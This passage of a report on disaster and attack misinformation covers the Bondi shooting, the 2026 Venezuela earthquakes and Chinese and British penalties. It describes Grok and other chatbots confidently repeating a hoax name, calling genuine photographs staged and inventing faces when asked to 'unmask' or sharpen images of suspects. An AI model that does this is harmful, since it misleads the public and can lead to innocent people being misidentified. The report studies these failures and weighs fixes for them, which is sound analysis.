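The file still contained Google's SynthID watermark, which anyone could check for by uploading the image to Google's Gemini chatbot. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all called the image real when asked to judge it by its appearance, according to Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*. One detection site put the chance that the image was AI-made at 9 percent when Gizmodo tried it, while what appears to be the same site put it at 97 percent for The Quint. The two outlets may have uploaded different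 versions of the image.

Ostrovsky told an Australian royal commission in June 2026 that the images were circulating while he was being prepared for surgery. He said the abuse was an attempt to "completely erase my experience", as Ynet reported in *‘Covered in ketchup’*. Some of the material was still online. Senior YouTube staff had reviewed a video questioning his injuries and decided it broke no rule, according to City Hub's *Royal Commission Examines YouTube Response To Bondi Attack Misinformation*.

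The other false claims had various origins. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* documents Grok's mistakes about real pictures, AAP describes a manipulated video of the prime minister, and ABC News Verify's *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack* explains a misread chart.

| False claim | Where it came from | Deliberate fabrication? |
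|---|---|---|
| Edward Crabtree disarmed the gunman | A fake news site, then users and Grok | Yes, by the site's author |
| Ostrovsky's injuries were makeup | An AI image | Yes, by its maker |
| The prime minister was canceling all Pakistanis' visas | A manipulated video | Yes |
| The video of al Ahmed showed a man climbing a palm tree | Grok | No |
| A picture of al Ahmed showed a hostage held by Hamas | Grok | No |
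| A scene from the attack showed Cyclone Alfred | Grok | No |
| People in Israel searched for the gunman's name beforehand | Random noise in Google's search statistics | None needed |

People looking for income also spread fake images. AAP FactCheck's *Fake news pages share AI image of wounded Bondi cop* traced an AI image of an injured policeman to Facebook pages run from Vietnam.

The three false claims that originated with Grok are trivial to attribute, because its account is public and xAI runs it. Attribution is also more useful here than when false claims come from a crowd, because one company can change the answers that every user receives, if it is willing to. When AFP asked xAI about the errors, it got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

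### Why chatbots fail in the first hours

A chatbot's language model learned from text people wrote before the attack, so the chatbot has to look up anything newer. It turns the question into a search, selects some of the pages or posts it finds, and generates an answer from their text. If the selected text is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too.

Right after an attack, false reports can outnumber reliable ones. In a June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots, NewsGuard (2025) found a false claim or a non-answer in 40 percent of responses, which it attributed partly to accurate reports being scarce or late. Scarce or late reporting can't fully explain the answers that named Crabtree, because al Ahmed's name was already public.

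The wording of the question probably contributed. Anyone who searched for "Edward Crabtree" shortly after midnight would mostly have found the hoax and posts repeating it, since people writing accurate reports about al Ahmed had no reason to mention that name. Repetition makes the hoax look well supported. Suppose each post naming Crabtree is twice as likely to appear if the name is right as if it is wrong. Ten independent posts would multiply the odds in its favor by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten copied one article, the odds should only double. A language model doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but it can overestimate the evidence in the same way if it treats copies as independent confirmation.

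Chatbots also rarely decline to answer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected 47,899 requests from X users in January and February 2026 for Grok to verify something. Among the posts for which they had Grok's answer, it declined to give a verdict on only 2.1 percent. Only 30.4 percent of its answers named or linked to a source, so readers of the others couldn't easily have noticed if a claim came from a day-old website.

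NewsGuard found that leading chatbots declined 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Over the same year, the share of responses containing false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent. The end of refusals explains part of this rise. In 2024, 18 of every 69 answers contained false claims, or 26 percent. If the chatbots had answered every question with that error rate, the share of false responses would have risen from 18 to 26 percent, about half of the actual increase. The effect could be larger if the chatbots had been declining the hardest questions.

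### Audits from 2026

Chatbots did much better in the largest recent test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February. The questions came from BBC articles published the same day, in six languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4), GPT-5 (85.0) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0). When the researchers removed the answer options on a later day, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 percent.

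In 71.5 percent of the errors, the chatbot had found either nothing useful or a source with different details. The chatbots rarely misread the right source. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, which could be a serious weakness after a flood or earthquake that mainly local journalists are covering.

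The researchers also added one false detail to some questions, as a user does by asking about Crabtree. Grok 4 answered 70 percent of these questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 55 percent, Claude 46 percent and GPT-5 19 percent. Flagging the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged it 80 percent of the time and Grok 59 percent, but Grok gave the correct facts more often.

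A chatbot can score 95 percent on this test and still fail as Grok did at Bondi, because every question on the test had a reliable published answer. NewsGuard instead starts from falsehoods that are already spreading. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten such claims, and they repeated them more than 28 percent of the time (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026)). That figure measures how chatbots handle popular falsehoods, not their error rate on news in general. In August 2026, chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Some of those stories had first appeared as early as December 2025, so journalists had time to publish corrections.

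Full Fact ran a test that came closer to conditions during a crisis. From February 2026, it put neutral questions to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterward. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, Grok mistook a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Some models corrected their answers after the fact-check was published, often citing it, and others did not. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked in total, so an error rate can't be calculated. Google objected that the models were out of date and said its Gemini website debunked the same claims. OpenAI said the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT product.

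Even professional fact-checkers disagree about many such posts. Wack and Warren cite a study in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a hired fact-checker on 57.9 percent of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3 percent.

### Faces that AI tools make up

Three months before Bondi, on 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a college in Utah. Before the authorities identified Tyler Robinson as the suspect, Grok named the wrong person in ten posts, according to CBS News. The misidentified person's name and face were soon circulating on X. After the FBI released blurry photographs, users asked Grok to sharpen them. PolitiFact found that Grok had replaced the flag and eagle on the man's shirt with random shapes and changed his sunglasses. In response to one request, Grok made him look like Nicolás Maduro. A Utah sheriff's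 office posted an "enhanced" picture with a Grok watermark, calling it a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later added a correction.

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR (2026) reported that users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, and it produced a face. One X user posted the result and asked whether anyone had seen him, according to Lead Stories. A Facebook post with an altered image asked people to help identify him and call the police. These users may well have wanted justice, but they were asking the public to look for a made-up face.

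An image tool can't recover detail that the camera didn't record. Take an invented example in which a face fills a square of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in all. Enlarging it to 512 by 512 requires 262,144 pixels, which is 1,024 for each original one. A huge number of different faces would shrink to the same blurry square. The tool picks one that looks plausible, given the faces it learned from:

p(face | picture) ∝ p(picture | face) × p(face)

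The first term on the right measures how well a candidate face fits the picture, and the second measures how common such faces are, based on what the tool has learned. Under a mask, every candidate mouth and chin fits equally well, so the tool fills in the hidden part from what it has learned about other people's faces. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced picture can be visually clear and still useless for identifying someone. In some versions of the Minneapolis image that PolitiFact examined, the man was smiling, although the mask hid his mouth in the original.

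A made-up face can resemble a real stranger, and users also gave the agent a false name, Steve Grove, that belongs to real people. Reddit users similarly misidentified someone from genuine photographs after the Boston bombing, but an AI tool makes the problem worse because it replaces a blurry image that people might doubt with a sharp portrait.

### What developers could change

Refusing to unmask or sharpen an unknown person's face is the easiest change to justify. Users lose nothing, because the tool can't recover the real face. A refusal by Grok wouldn't stop all the fake pictures, since Gizmodo (2026) found that people had also made some of the agent with tools that Gizmodo couldn't identify. But Grok was unusually convenient because it answered in public, directly under the post.

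A developer could have its chatbot decline to name a suspect until the police or several established outlets have done so. This would have prevented the ten Grok posts about Kirk's killing, and it would help in cases such as the Southport attack of 2024, when a false name for the attacker spread online. The chatbot would have to check the original police statement, since social media users sometimes invent such statements, as they did in Boston. A ban on naming anybody would be excessive, since it would also have stopped Grok from crediting al Ahmed.

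Stating uncertainty is useful only if the answer explains what is uncertain. When Grok offered both Crabtree and al Ahmed, it gave a hoax roughly the same weight as a television network's report. A better answer would have explained that the name Crabtree came from one website, registered that day. Software can check a domain's age automatically, and a chatbot could disregard new "news" sites during an attack with little downside.

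A chatbot that answered every question with suspicion would also mislead people. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Many of those ratings may be wrong, but users evidently question a lot of accurate posts. After the Bondi shooting, Grok labeled a genuine photograph of a bloodied survivor as staged, and users shared its answer as evidence against him.

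A fixed delay would have done little in Sydney. If Grok had refused all questions about the attack for four hours, it would have started answering again at 10:40 p.m., well before its first known answer about Crabtree. A better rule would have the chatbot decline to answer until at least two outlets have independently reported the relevant fact. Any delay should exempt questions about shelter, evacuation or medical help, because leaving them unanswered can be dangerous.

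The last option is to make chatbots rely on verified sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* draws the conclusion in its title from a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found cases in ordinary use where Grok correctly answered questions about the Iran conflict by citing fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh. This approach requires that fact-checkers exist in the relevant language and have already published something on the claim. For images, developers could let their chatbots check one another's watermarks, which would have exposed the picture of Ostrovsky without waiting for fact-checkers.

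A chatbot limited to approved outlets would also miss true reports from witnesses, such as the first tweets about the 2010 tsunami in Chile. A chatbot without that limit could label such reports as unconfirmed and link to the original posts, so that people near the coast could decide to leave.

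## The Venezuela earthquakes of 2026: spontaneous rumors blamed on an enemy

At 6:04 p.m. on 24 June 2026 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck northern Venezuela, and one of magnitude 7.5 followed 39 seconds later. The coastal state of La Guaira, near Caracas, suffered most. By 3 August the official death toll had reached 6,125, according to *Opacidad institucional y derecho a la información* (2026), a report by the Venezuelan free-expression group Espacio Público. Venezuelan fact-checkers concluded that ordinary people, acting without a common plan, had produced most of the false content that followed. The government blamed foreign "laboratories" that it said were fabricating news for money.

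### A shortage of reliable news

Six months before the earthquakes, *Venezuela's holidays shadowed by rumors* (Mogollón and McDonnell, 2025) reported that social media fed new rumors daily, partly because Venezuelans had so little access to independent news. Dozens of independent news sites were still blocked inside the country when the earthquakes struck, according to *Denying is not fact-checking* (2026), a statement by the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News. Access to X had been restricted since August 2024, although several internet providers began to lift that block after the earthquakes.

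The earthquakes also put at least four radio stations in La Guaira out of action. Telecommunications were unstable across the affected areas, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report No.3* (2026).

Even the number of missing people was uncertain. Espacio Público reports that national officials last gave an estimate on 30 June, of 157. On 4 August the governor of La Guaira put the number at 1,579, based on what families had told him, and warned that some of these people might already be among the dead. A citizens' website listed more than 29,000, although the human rights group Provea said no public record supported that figure. A UN estimate was about 50,000, more than 300 times the national government's last figure. A fact-checker could not have rated a post that said 20,000 people were missing. In Allport and Postman's terms, the subject was very important and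 the evidence was very ambiguous.

### Game footage, old collapses and an invented rescue

One video showed two towers leaning into each other and shattering. A single X post of it drew more than 5.5 million views, according to Soch Fact Check (2026), and captions on X and Facebook invoked the Day of Judgment. Lead Stories judged the clip to be AI or computer graphics. It ran the clip through the detection tool Hive, which rated it 98.6 percent likely to be AI-generated.

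Soch Fact Check got a similar score from Hive, but it also examined a copy that the Lebanese outlet An-Nahar had found on YouTube, uploaded in October 2023. Its title described it as an earthquake simulation in the video game Teardown. Hive was therefore probably wrong that the clip was AI-generated, although the scene was fake. A Russian-language TikTok account had since used the clip to advertise bunkers, and an Instagram user had used it to illustrate how soil affects earthquake damage, with a caption calling it an animation.

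Much of the other material was real footage of other events. Briceño (2026), in *Fact-checking 5 videos that falsely depict scenes from Venezuela’s earthquakes*, traced one collapsing building to a 2023 demolition in Turkey and another to the Turkish earthquake of February 2023. A video of a mother shielding her child had been online since 2025. One X post claimed that laser beams had scanned the ground just before the earthquake, but its video had circulated since at least March. People had made similar claims about lasers after the Maui fires.

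Some of the false material was AI-made. Two days after the earthquakes, Spain's public broadcaster described fake building collapses and recreated victims (Navarro Sorolla, 2026, *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela*). Fact Crescendo's *Multiple Viral Videos Falsely Linked to the Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026) found both artificial clips and old foreign footage among the most widely shared videos. There seems to be no count of how much was AI-made, and the towers show that a count based on detector scores could be too high.

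A written falsehood may have hurt one family more than any of these videos did. On 28 June someone posted on Instagram that rescuers had pulled eight-year-old Lucas Gámez alive from a building in Caraballeda, and that his parents had confirmed it. His mother said the same day that he was still missing and that the rescuers had found an adult's body. The rumor may have started when someone misunderstood or embellished news of that search.

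Officials counted 6,462 people rescued, so fact-checkers could not assume that reports of surprising rescues were false. In early July, a Facebook post said that a family of four had survived 12 days under the rubble. Maldita.es' *¿Rescatan a una familia con vida 12 días después del terremoto?* (2026) listed this as a claim that nobody had yet investigated.

### Why fact-checkers thought the wave was spontaneous

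In a statement on 4 July, ten days after the earthquakes, Cazadores de Fake News called this the largest episode of false and misleading information it had ever documented. It said that most of the information did not appear to come from coordinated campaigns by politicians, media or other influential actors. People were asking about missing children, where rescue teams were and what had happened to the aid. Some shared false claims because they confirmed their criticism of the ruling party. Others made things up hoping to weaken a government they rejected, and a few ran phishing scams that exploited vague official announcements about aid.

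The statement gives no counts and no analysis of how accounts were connected, so the finding is mostly an expert judgment based on the group's own monitoring and on earlier cases. Cazadores de Fake News had documented waves of child-abduction rumors every year from 2020 to 2024, and nobody had proved that a campaign was behind the worst of them. Outsiders also can't see most private messages, which were important in La Guaira.

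The judgment still deserves to be taken seriously. The group had previously investigated coordinated manipulation by the ruling party, so it knew what an organized campaign in Venezuela could look like. Its conclusion also didn't favor either side. The group said that some government opponents were fabricating content, and that it had not detected the ruling party's old techniques this time.

The group did not rule out that some opponents of acting president Delcy Rodríguez were running coordinated campaigns. It said proving this would require suitable methods and that nobody had publicly presented such proof. Each phishing scam, by contrast, has an operator who collects the money or data, and identifying that person could stop the scam.

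### The tsunami rumor in La Guaira

The false claim with the clearest effects was that a tsunami was about to hit La Guaira. It had some basis, since the Dominican Republic had issued a real tsunami alert for its southern coast after the earthquakes and then lifted it, as Dominican Today's *Tsunami alert lifted for Dominican Republic’s southern coast* (2026) reported.

On the night of 25 June, people in La Guaira received voice messages telling them to get away from the beaches. Other people posted videos, taken out of context, as proof that the sea was drawing back. Vega Lavado (2026), in *Venezuela*, a report for the Peruvian channel América TV, says that thousands of people abandoned their temporary camps, adding to congestion on evacuation routes. With phone networks failing, people couldn't check the warning on government websites, so they forwarded it. According to Cazadores de Fake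 News, residents, not news media, spread the rumor.

Neither account mentions AI. Someone could have used AI to generate one of the voice messages, and there is no sign that anyone examined the recordings. But a frightened person with a phone could have recorded them just as easily. Watermarks and AI labels would not have helped against a real voice or a real video of a different beach.

Running was a sensible choice for each person who heard the warning. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, L the loss from staying if it is true, and c the cost of running for nothing. Running is worthwhile if

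p × L > c

If being caught by a tsunami is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted night, people should run whenever p is above 0.1 percent. Suppose someone gives the warning a 5 percent chance of being true and thinks officials would deny a real tsunami one time in ten. By the same rule as for FEMA's denials, an official denial lowers p to about 0.5 percent, so that person should still run. The calculation leaves out the harm to others, such as people trapped under buildings when their rescuers flee or their ambulance gets stuck in traffic.

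Late that night, Interior Minister Diosdado Cabello said from a military command post in La Guaira that there was no tsunami alert anywhere in Venezuela and that the sea was calm, state radio reported (Perez, 2026, *Ministro Cabello desmiente falsa alerta de tsunami*). Cazadores de Fake News says that people stopped fleeing only after local fact-checkers and the authorities had debunked the rumor, but its statement does not separate their effects. The rumor must also have become less believable as hours passed without a wave.

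The rumor returned in July. This time the government's seismological institute, Funvisis, explained that a tsunami requires the seabed to move vertically, whereas the ground at La Guaira moves horizontally (El Carabobeño's *Funvisis descarta alerta de tsunami en La Guaira* (2026)). This explanation is better than a bare denial, because people can apply it to the next rumor without trusting a minister. But a mostly horizontal earthquake near Palu, Indonesia, was followed by a deadly tsunami in 2018, so people on the coast should still leave if they feel a long, strong earthquake.

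### The charge against foreign laboratories

At first Cabello blamed the tsunami rumor on "unscrupulous people" who wanted to harm La Guaira, according to RT en Español's *Una mentira puede costar vidas humanas* (2026). By 15 July his accusation was much more specific. He said on his television program that "laboratories" had created the tsunami story and that laboratories outside Venezuela were behind the journalists who had come to cover the disaster, with "great coordination and payments," according to RT en Español's *Cabello denuncia "laboratorios mediáticos" que fabrican "noticias falsas" para generar caos* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet with its own interest in stories about hostile Western media, but it quoted Cabello at length and linked to Venezuelan news accounts that had posted his remarks.

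None of the quoted remarks identifies a laboratory, a payment or an account that started the rumor. Cabello said he had collected the false stories these media published after the earthquakes. Such a collection could show that journalists made mistakes or lied, but not that anyone coordinated them. The argument that enemies benefited from the panic is contextual evidence, which is not enough for a sound attribution by the standards investigators applied to the Maui campaign.

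Venezuelan officials had more reason than most to suspect foreigners, because US forces had captured their previous president less than six months earlier. Cazadores de Fake News also left open the possibility of organized campaigns by domestic opponents. Those grounds for suspicion would justify an investigation, but not telling the public that paid foreign laboratories were responsible.

The accusation was also convenient for officials, who were facing criticism for their own slow response. Cabello said that the rumor had driven away rescuers and doctors, and Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, said that it had delayed rescues on 25 June. Both claims are plausible, and Vega Lavado adds that police had to leave areas where they were trying to control looting. But officials gave no estimate of how many rescues were affected. Espacio Público says that rescue teams started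 work only 48 hours after the earthquakes, which would be about a day after the panic. This can't be true of every team, since state radio described rescues already under way on 25 June. But if it is true of many, the rumor explains little of the delay.

### What a mistaken attribution costs

Wrong attribution does harm of its own, and here it harmed journalists first. Cabello described those who had come to Venezuela as the worst of the world's *palangrismo*, a word for taking illicit payments to publish lies. Cazadores de Fake News also reports that an official X account, Miraflores al Momento, presented an international news outlet and one of its journalists as part of a "fake news" machine. Reporters on the ground are the main source for confirming or rejecting a rumor, so treating them as conspirators makes rumors harder to check.

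Miraflores al Momento existed before the earthquakes. It mixes official statements and flattering videos of the acting president with posts stamped "FAKE", in the style of independent fact-checkers. One denial rested on the testimony of a single rescue worker. Cazadores de Fake News accepts that a government may answer false claims about itself, and praises the official denial of the tsunami. It objects to denials that look like fact-checks but offer only the word of the party being criticized. Readers learn nothing from a "FAKE" stamp if the government puts it on true and false criticism alike. X was also an odd choice, because many Venezuelans could not easily reach the site until providers began to lift the block.

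Cazadores de Fake News says these denials doubled its workload, because its staff had to check the official denial as well as the original rumor. The official claims did need checking. In the speech where he condemned lies about the disaster, Rodríguez said that 7,707,063 tonnes of foreign aid had arrived, according to RT. At 100 tonnes per cargo plane, that would take about 77,000 flights in a week. Rodríguez or RT probably made an innocent mistake and gave kilograms as tonnes, but a stranger who posted the same number might have received a "FAKE" stamp.

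Suspicion of enemies also affected rescue sites. Francisco Lermanda, a Chilean rescue worker, complained that soldiers in La Guaira kept asking for identification and said they had orders to check for spies working for "the Yankees" or the Chileans. Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026) reported this complaint more than a week before Cabello's television program, so the program can't have caused the checks, but both reflect a habit of suspecting foreign involvement.

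In Espacio Público's survey, seven of ten health workers said they were afraid to speak publicly. Of 23 people who answered for their communities, four reported that officials had threatened people, for example with losing subsidized food, to stop them from photographing collapsed buildings. The sample is far too small to represent the country, and the survey doesn't link these threats to the theory about laboratories. But if officials discourage genuine photographs, fewer will circulate alongside the fakes, and fact-checkers will have less to compare the fakes with.

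Cabello's denial of the tsunami would have been just as useful to the people running from the beach if he had not blamed anyone.

Cazadores de Fake News proposes that state institutions, fact-checkers, news media and humanitarian groups validate casualty and damage figures together. Joint validation could work for the number of missing people, which was still in dispute six weeks after the earthquakes, and it would reduce the ambiguity that rumors depend on. It would be too slow for a tsunami warning.

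### How much harm AI content does

The towers had millions of views and no obvious consequences, while voice messages of unknown reach sent thousands of people running. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues offer a way to think about this difference in their study of 112 fakes, published in October 2026. They used articles that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about claims possibly involving AI. For each claim, Full Fact's staff considered 14 points, which amount to four questions. A claim had substantive potential for specific harm only if the answer to all four was yes.

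| Question, in order | Claims that failed here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it create a substantially false picture? | 17 | An AI image of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, where he really was |
| Would acting on it have consequences? | 19 | A sports car that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognized as fake |
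| Could believers act on it, and would they want to? | 6 | Hurricane Melissa seen from above |

Of the 112 claims, 66 (58.9 percent) failed one of the questions and 46 passed them all. The 46 included claims that could contribute to riots, financial losses or abuse of individuals, such as the fake picture of the Bondi survivor Arsen Ostrovsky. More than half of the claims with at least a million views had little or no potential for specific harm, so popularity was a poor guide to that potential. Accidents, disasters and emergencies made up 13.4 percent of the sample.

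The same questions sort the Venezuelan material fairly well. People who believed the colliding towers were real still learned correctly that buildings had collapsed in Venezuela, and most viewers abroad could do little except pray or donate. The false rescue of Lucas Gámez could have mattered if even a few searchers had believed it and gone elsewhere. The phishing scams could cost people money. The tsunami rumor, which apparently involved no AI, meets every criterion because it was false, called for immediate action, and reached people who could and did act.

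The 58.9 percent covers only claims Full Fact chose to check, partly because they might affect people's lives, so harmless material is probably more common among AI fakes as a whole. AI's role was also uncertain in many of the 112 cases. Full Fact was unequivocal about it in 33 and called it almost certain in another 13. The study estimates potential for harm and doesn't show that any particular harm occurred.

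The result could depend heavily on where the audience lives. The Melissa video failed the last question mainly because most of the people who believed it lived outside the hurricane's path. A fact-checker in Jamaica looking at local WhatsApp groups might have seen different videos and reached a different answer. The method could therefore underestimate harm where a disaster is happening, particularly if fakes spread through private messages.

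The method also does not count a false belief or a brief spell of fear as a specific harm, so it would ignore the distress of a mother who reads a false report that her missing son is alive. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues treat damage to public trust separately, and think 94 of the 112 claims contributed to it at least slightly.

Fact-checkers could use these four questions to decide what to check first, without knowing who posted a claim. A message telling people near the coast to run would come before a dramatic video with 5 million views abroad. Platforms could help by telling fact-checkers roughly where a post's audience is.

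Most of the misleading clips from the Himalayan flood two months later, such as the elephant rescue, would probably fail the second or fourth question. The video of a jet bombing a dam is more worrying, because people near a border who believe someone caused the flood deliberately may want to retaliate. The imaginary enemy came from a social media caption in Nepal's case and from a minister on television in Venezuela's.

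## Legal penalties for people who post false disaster content: China, Britain and Japan

Police in China, Britain and Japan have arrested or detained people for posting false content about disasters and attacks. These cases depend on attribution, but the police only have to identify one person, which they can often do, rather than a network or a foreign sponsor. It is less clear what an arrest achieves when thousands of other people have separately posted the same thing.

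By the time the police find the person responsible for a false post, most of its eventual audience has usually seen it. Penalties therefore have to work mainly by deterring other people from posting. In principle, deterrence can work against many people posting independently, because the police don't have to catch them all.

### China: detention within days

Chinese police can use two main laws. *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (2026), from Guizhou's provincial broadcaster, 贵州广播电视台, prints the text of both. Under the public security law, police can detain someone for five to ten days for deliberately disrupting public order by spreading rumors or falsely reporting a danger, epidemic or disaster. They can also add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140). In minor cases, the penalty is up to five days' detention or a fine. Police impose these penalties without a trial.

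China's criminal law covers people who invent a disaster and publicize it, or who spread a report of a disaster they know is invented. They face up to three years in prison if this seriously disrupts social order, and three to seven years if the consequences are serious.

In 2023, Chinese police detained a ChatGPT user over an AI-written story about an invented train crash in Gansu province, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*.

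The best-known case followed the earthquake that struck Dingri county in Tibet on 7 January 2025 and killed more than 100 people. Social media users shared AI-made pictures of a small boy buried in rubble. Police in neighboring Qinghai province detained a user for linking the pictures to the earthquake, according to *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*. The pictures' creator had said they were AI-made, so the police punished the person who added the false claim rather than the person who made the images, which seems right. Fact-checkers could not punish whoever first presented a labeled hurricane simulation as Hurricane Melissa.

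But Chinese police can't do much about people who post from abroad. Abrar's *Old and AI-generated images circulated following Tibet earthquake* describes a Facebook post with an AI-made picture of a child trapped under debris, next to photographs of disasters from 14 and 16 years earlier. Facebook is blocked in China, so many of the people who shared such posts probably lived elsewhere.

In 2026 police detained someone who had posted a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post carried an AI label. The detention lasted six days, according to a Chinese report cited by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. They conclude that labeling a video as AI-made does not excuse a false claim about an emergency. That is reasonable, since many viewers miss labels and reposts often lose them. But punishing people who label their videos also weakens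 the incentive to do so. On X, by contrast, creators can avoid losing payments by disclosing that a war video is AI-made.

A more serious case concerned the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist site in Hunan province. On 26 April 2026, just before a national holiday, a user surnamed Ma posted an AI-made video of the bridge breaking and tourists falling from it. Alarmed visitors phoned the site to ask whether the bridge had collapsed, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026). Police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma. The term covers both pretrial detention and bail, and does not imply a conviction.

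Ma's was the first of ten AI-rumor cases that the police ministry published on 24 November 2026. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes the list as part of the "Clean Internet 2026" campaign. Three of the cases led to criminal measures and seven to administrative penalties. Only two involved fake disaster scenes, the bridge and a flooded night market in Guangzhou. The others included an invented norovirus outbreak, a forged post by a celebrity and a false story about exam results. In eight of the ten cases, police said the poster wanted attention and followers. The ministry chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common each motive is.

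Police also acted against fake flood content that summer, detaining four people and penalizing 23 others by mid-July, according to OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports. The summary states that the fakes disrupted emergency work in several provinces but gives no details, so the claim is hard to assess. Most Chinese enforcement targets posts and accounts rather than people. Wu and colleagues report that one 2026 campaign removed more than 5.6 million items and sanctioned about 49,000 accounts, though these totals cover every kind of illegal content.

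Chinese police can act within days. On 12 June 2026 a little plaster fell from a wall in a Shanghai metro station. The next day a 50-year-old woman in another part of the country used AI to make a video of a station ceiling collapsing. By 15 June Shanghai's public transport police had announced that she had been detained with help from police where she lived. Chinese platforms have to verify their users' identities, so investigators can often start with a name. A country that allowed anonymous accounts would have to give up a good deal of privacy to match this speed.

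Even two days would have been too slow for the tsunami rumor in La Guaira, which emptied camps in a single night.

### Hearsay and true reports

Both Chinese laws require the person to have acted deliberately, but police have punished people for repeating what they heard. On 17 July 2026, part of a mountain collapsed onto apartment buildings in Pengshui county, Chongqing. Three days later, 千龙网's *公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频（2026·07·20）* (2026) carried a police notice about three cases. One user had called the collapse an earthquake, and another had presented a video of it as a landslide in a different town. Police said both users knew their claims were false.

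In the third case, two users wrote that an exploding fireworks warehouse had caused the collapse. Police said the users had heard this from others and posted it without checking. Police did not say in the notice that either user knew it was false. They penalized two neighbors for what Shibutani called joint problem-solving, in this case trying to explain a loud and frightening event. None of the three cases seems to have involved AI.

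People with far more resources make the same kind of mistake. After a bridge under construction collapsed in Jiangsu province on 2 February 2026, killing five people, a user of the video app Douyin posted what was probably an AI animation of a construction photograph. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) found that a local television station in Inner Mongolia shared the clip and used parts of it in a news segment before deleting its post. A rule against unverified falsehoods would also cover the station's editors if it were applied evenly.

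A newer difficulty is that the person who posts a fake may not have made it. In October 2026 police in Sichuan punished a blogger surnamed Qiu for posting a picture of a collapsed building that Qiu's daughter had generated, according to 中华网's *警方辟谣四川五通桥一处楼房垮掉 AI生成图片引发关注* (2026). Qiu presumably knew where the picture came from. Judging by China Daily's account, an employee in Datong whom police punished for using AI tools to fabricate text and video of a workshop explosion must also have known that the story was false. But someone who trusts a chatbot's answer, as some of Grok's users did after the Bondi shooting, might not know that it is false.

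The more fundamental objection is that officials who can punish rumors also decide what counts as one. *21 Tibetan netizens interrogated and punished for sharing updates on Dingri earthquake*, published by Phayul, a news site run by Tibetan exiles, reports that authorities also banned livestreams from the area and forced people to close accounts. Officials said they were suppressing rumors. Some of the 21 may have posted untrue things, but outsiders had no good way to check. By 24 January, no international news outlet had been able to report directly from the earthquake area, according to International Campaign for Tibet's *Tibet Earthquake* (2025). Fair Observer's *Tibet and the Earthquake China Doesn’t Want You to See* (2025) reports that rights groups and exiles doubted the official death toll. Both Phayul and the campaign group oppose Chinese rule in Tibet, but independent reporters could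 have tested their claims if China had let them in.

Chinese censors also deleted accurate reporting after the flood of August 2026 on the border between Nepal and Tibet. DW (2026) describes one deleted article, which pointed out that mudslides had hit the port of Gyirong in three successive flood seasons. The port had reopened only eight months before the flood destroyed it again, and the article raised the question of why the authorities had rebuilt on the same site.

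A penalty for honest mistakes can do more harm than good. Suppose 100 residents of different villages each see signs of a landslide, and 80 of them are right. If fear of detention keeps half of them quiet, and being right makes no difference to who stays quiet, the public avoids 10 false alarms but loses 40 true warnings. The real balance could be worse, because a witness gains little from posting and even a small risk may deter them, while someone who expects income from a fake has a reason to take that risk.

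### Britain: a false name after Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and wounded ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, in northwest England. Police did not name him because of his age. Within hours, social media users were calling the attacker "Ali Al-Shakati" and saying he was an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. Somebody had made the name up, and the attacker, Axel Rudakubana, was born in Cardiff.

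By the following afternoon, more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the false name, including some that questioned it, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Police said the name was wrong, but that evening rioters attacked a mosque in Southport, and riots broke out in other towns over the next week. The riots continued for several days after a judge allowed the press to name Rudakubana on 1 August. Correcting the name was not enough to stop people who were already angry about immigration.

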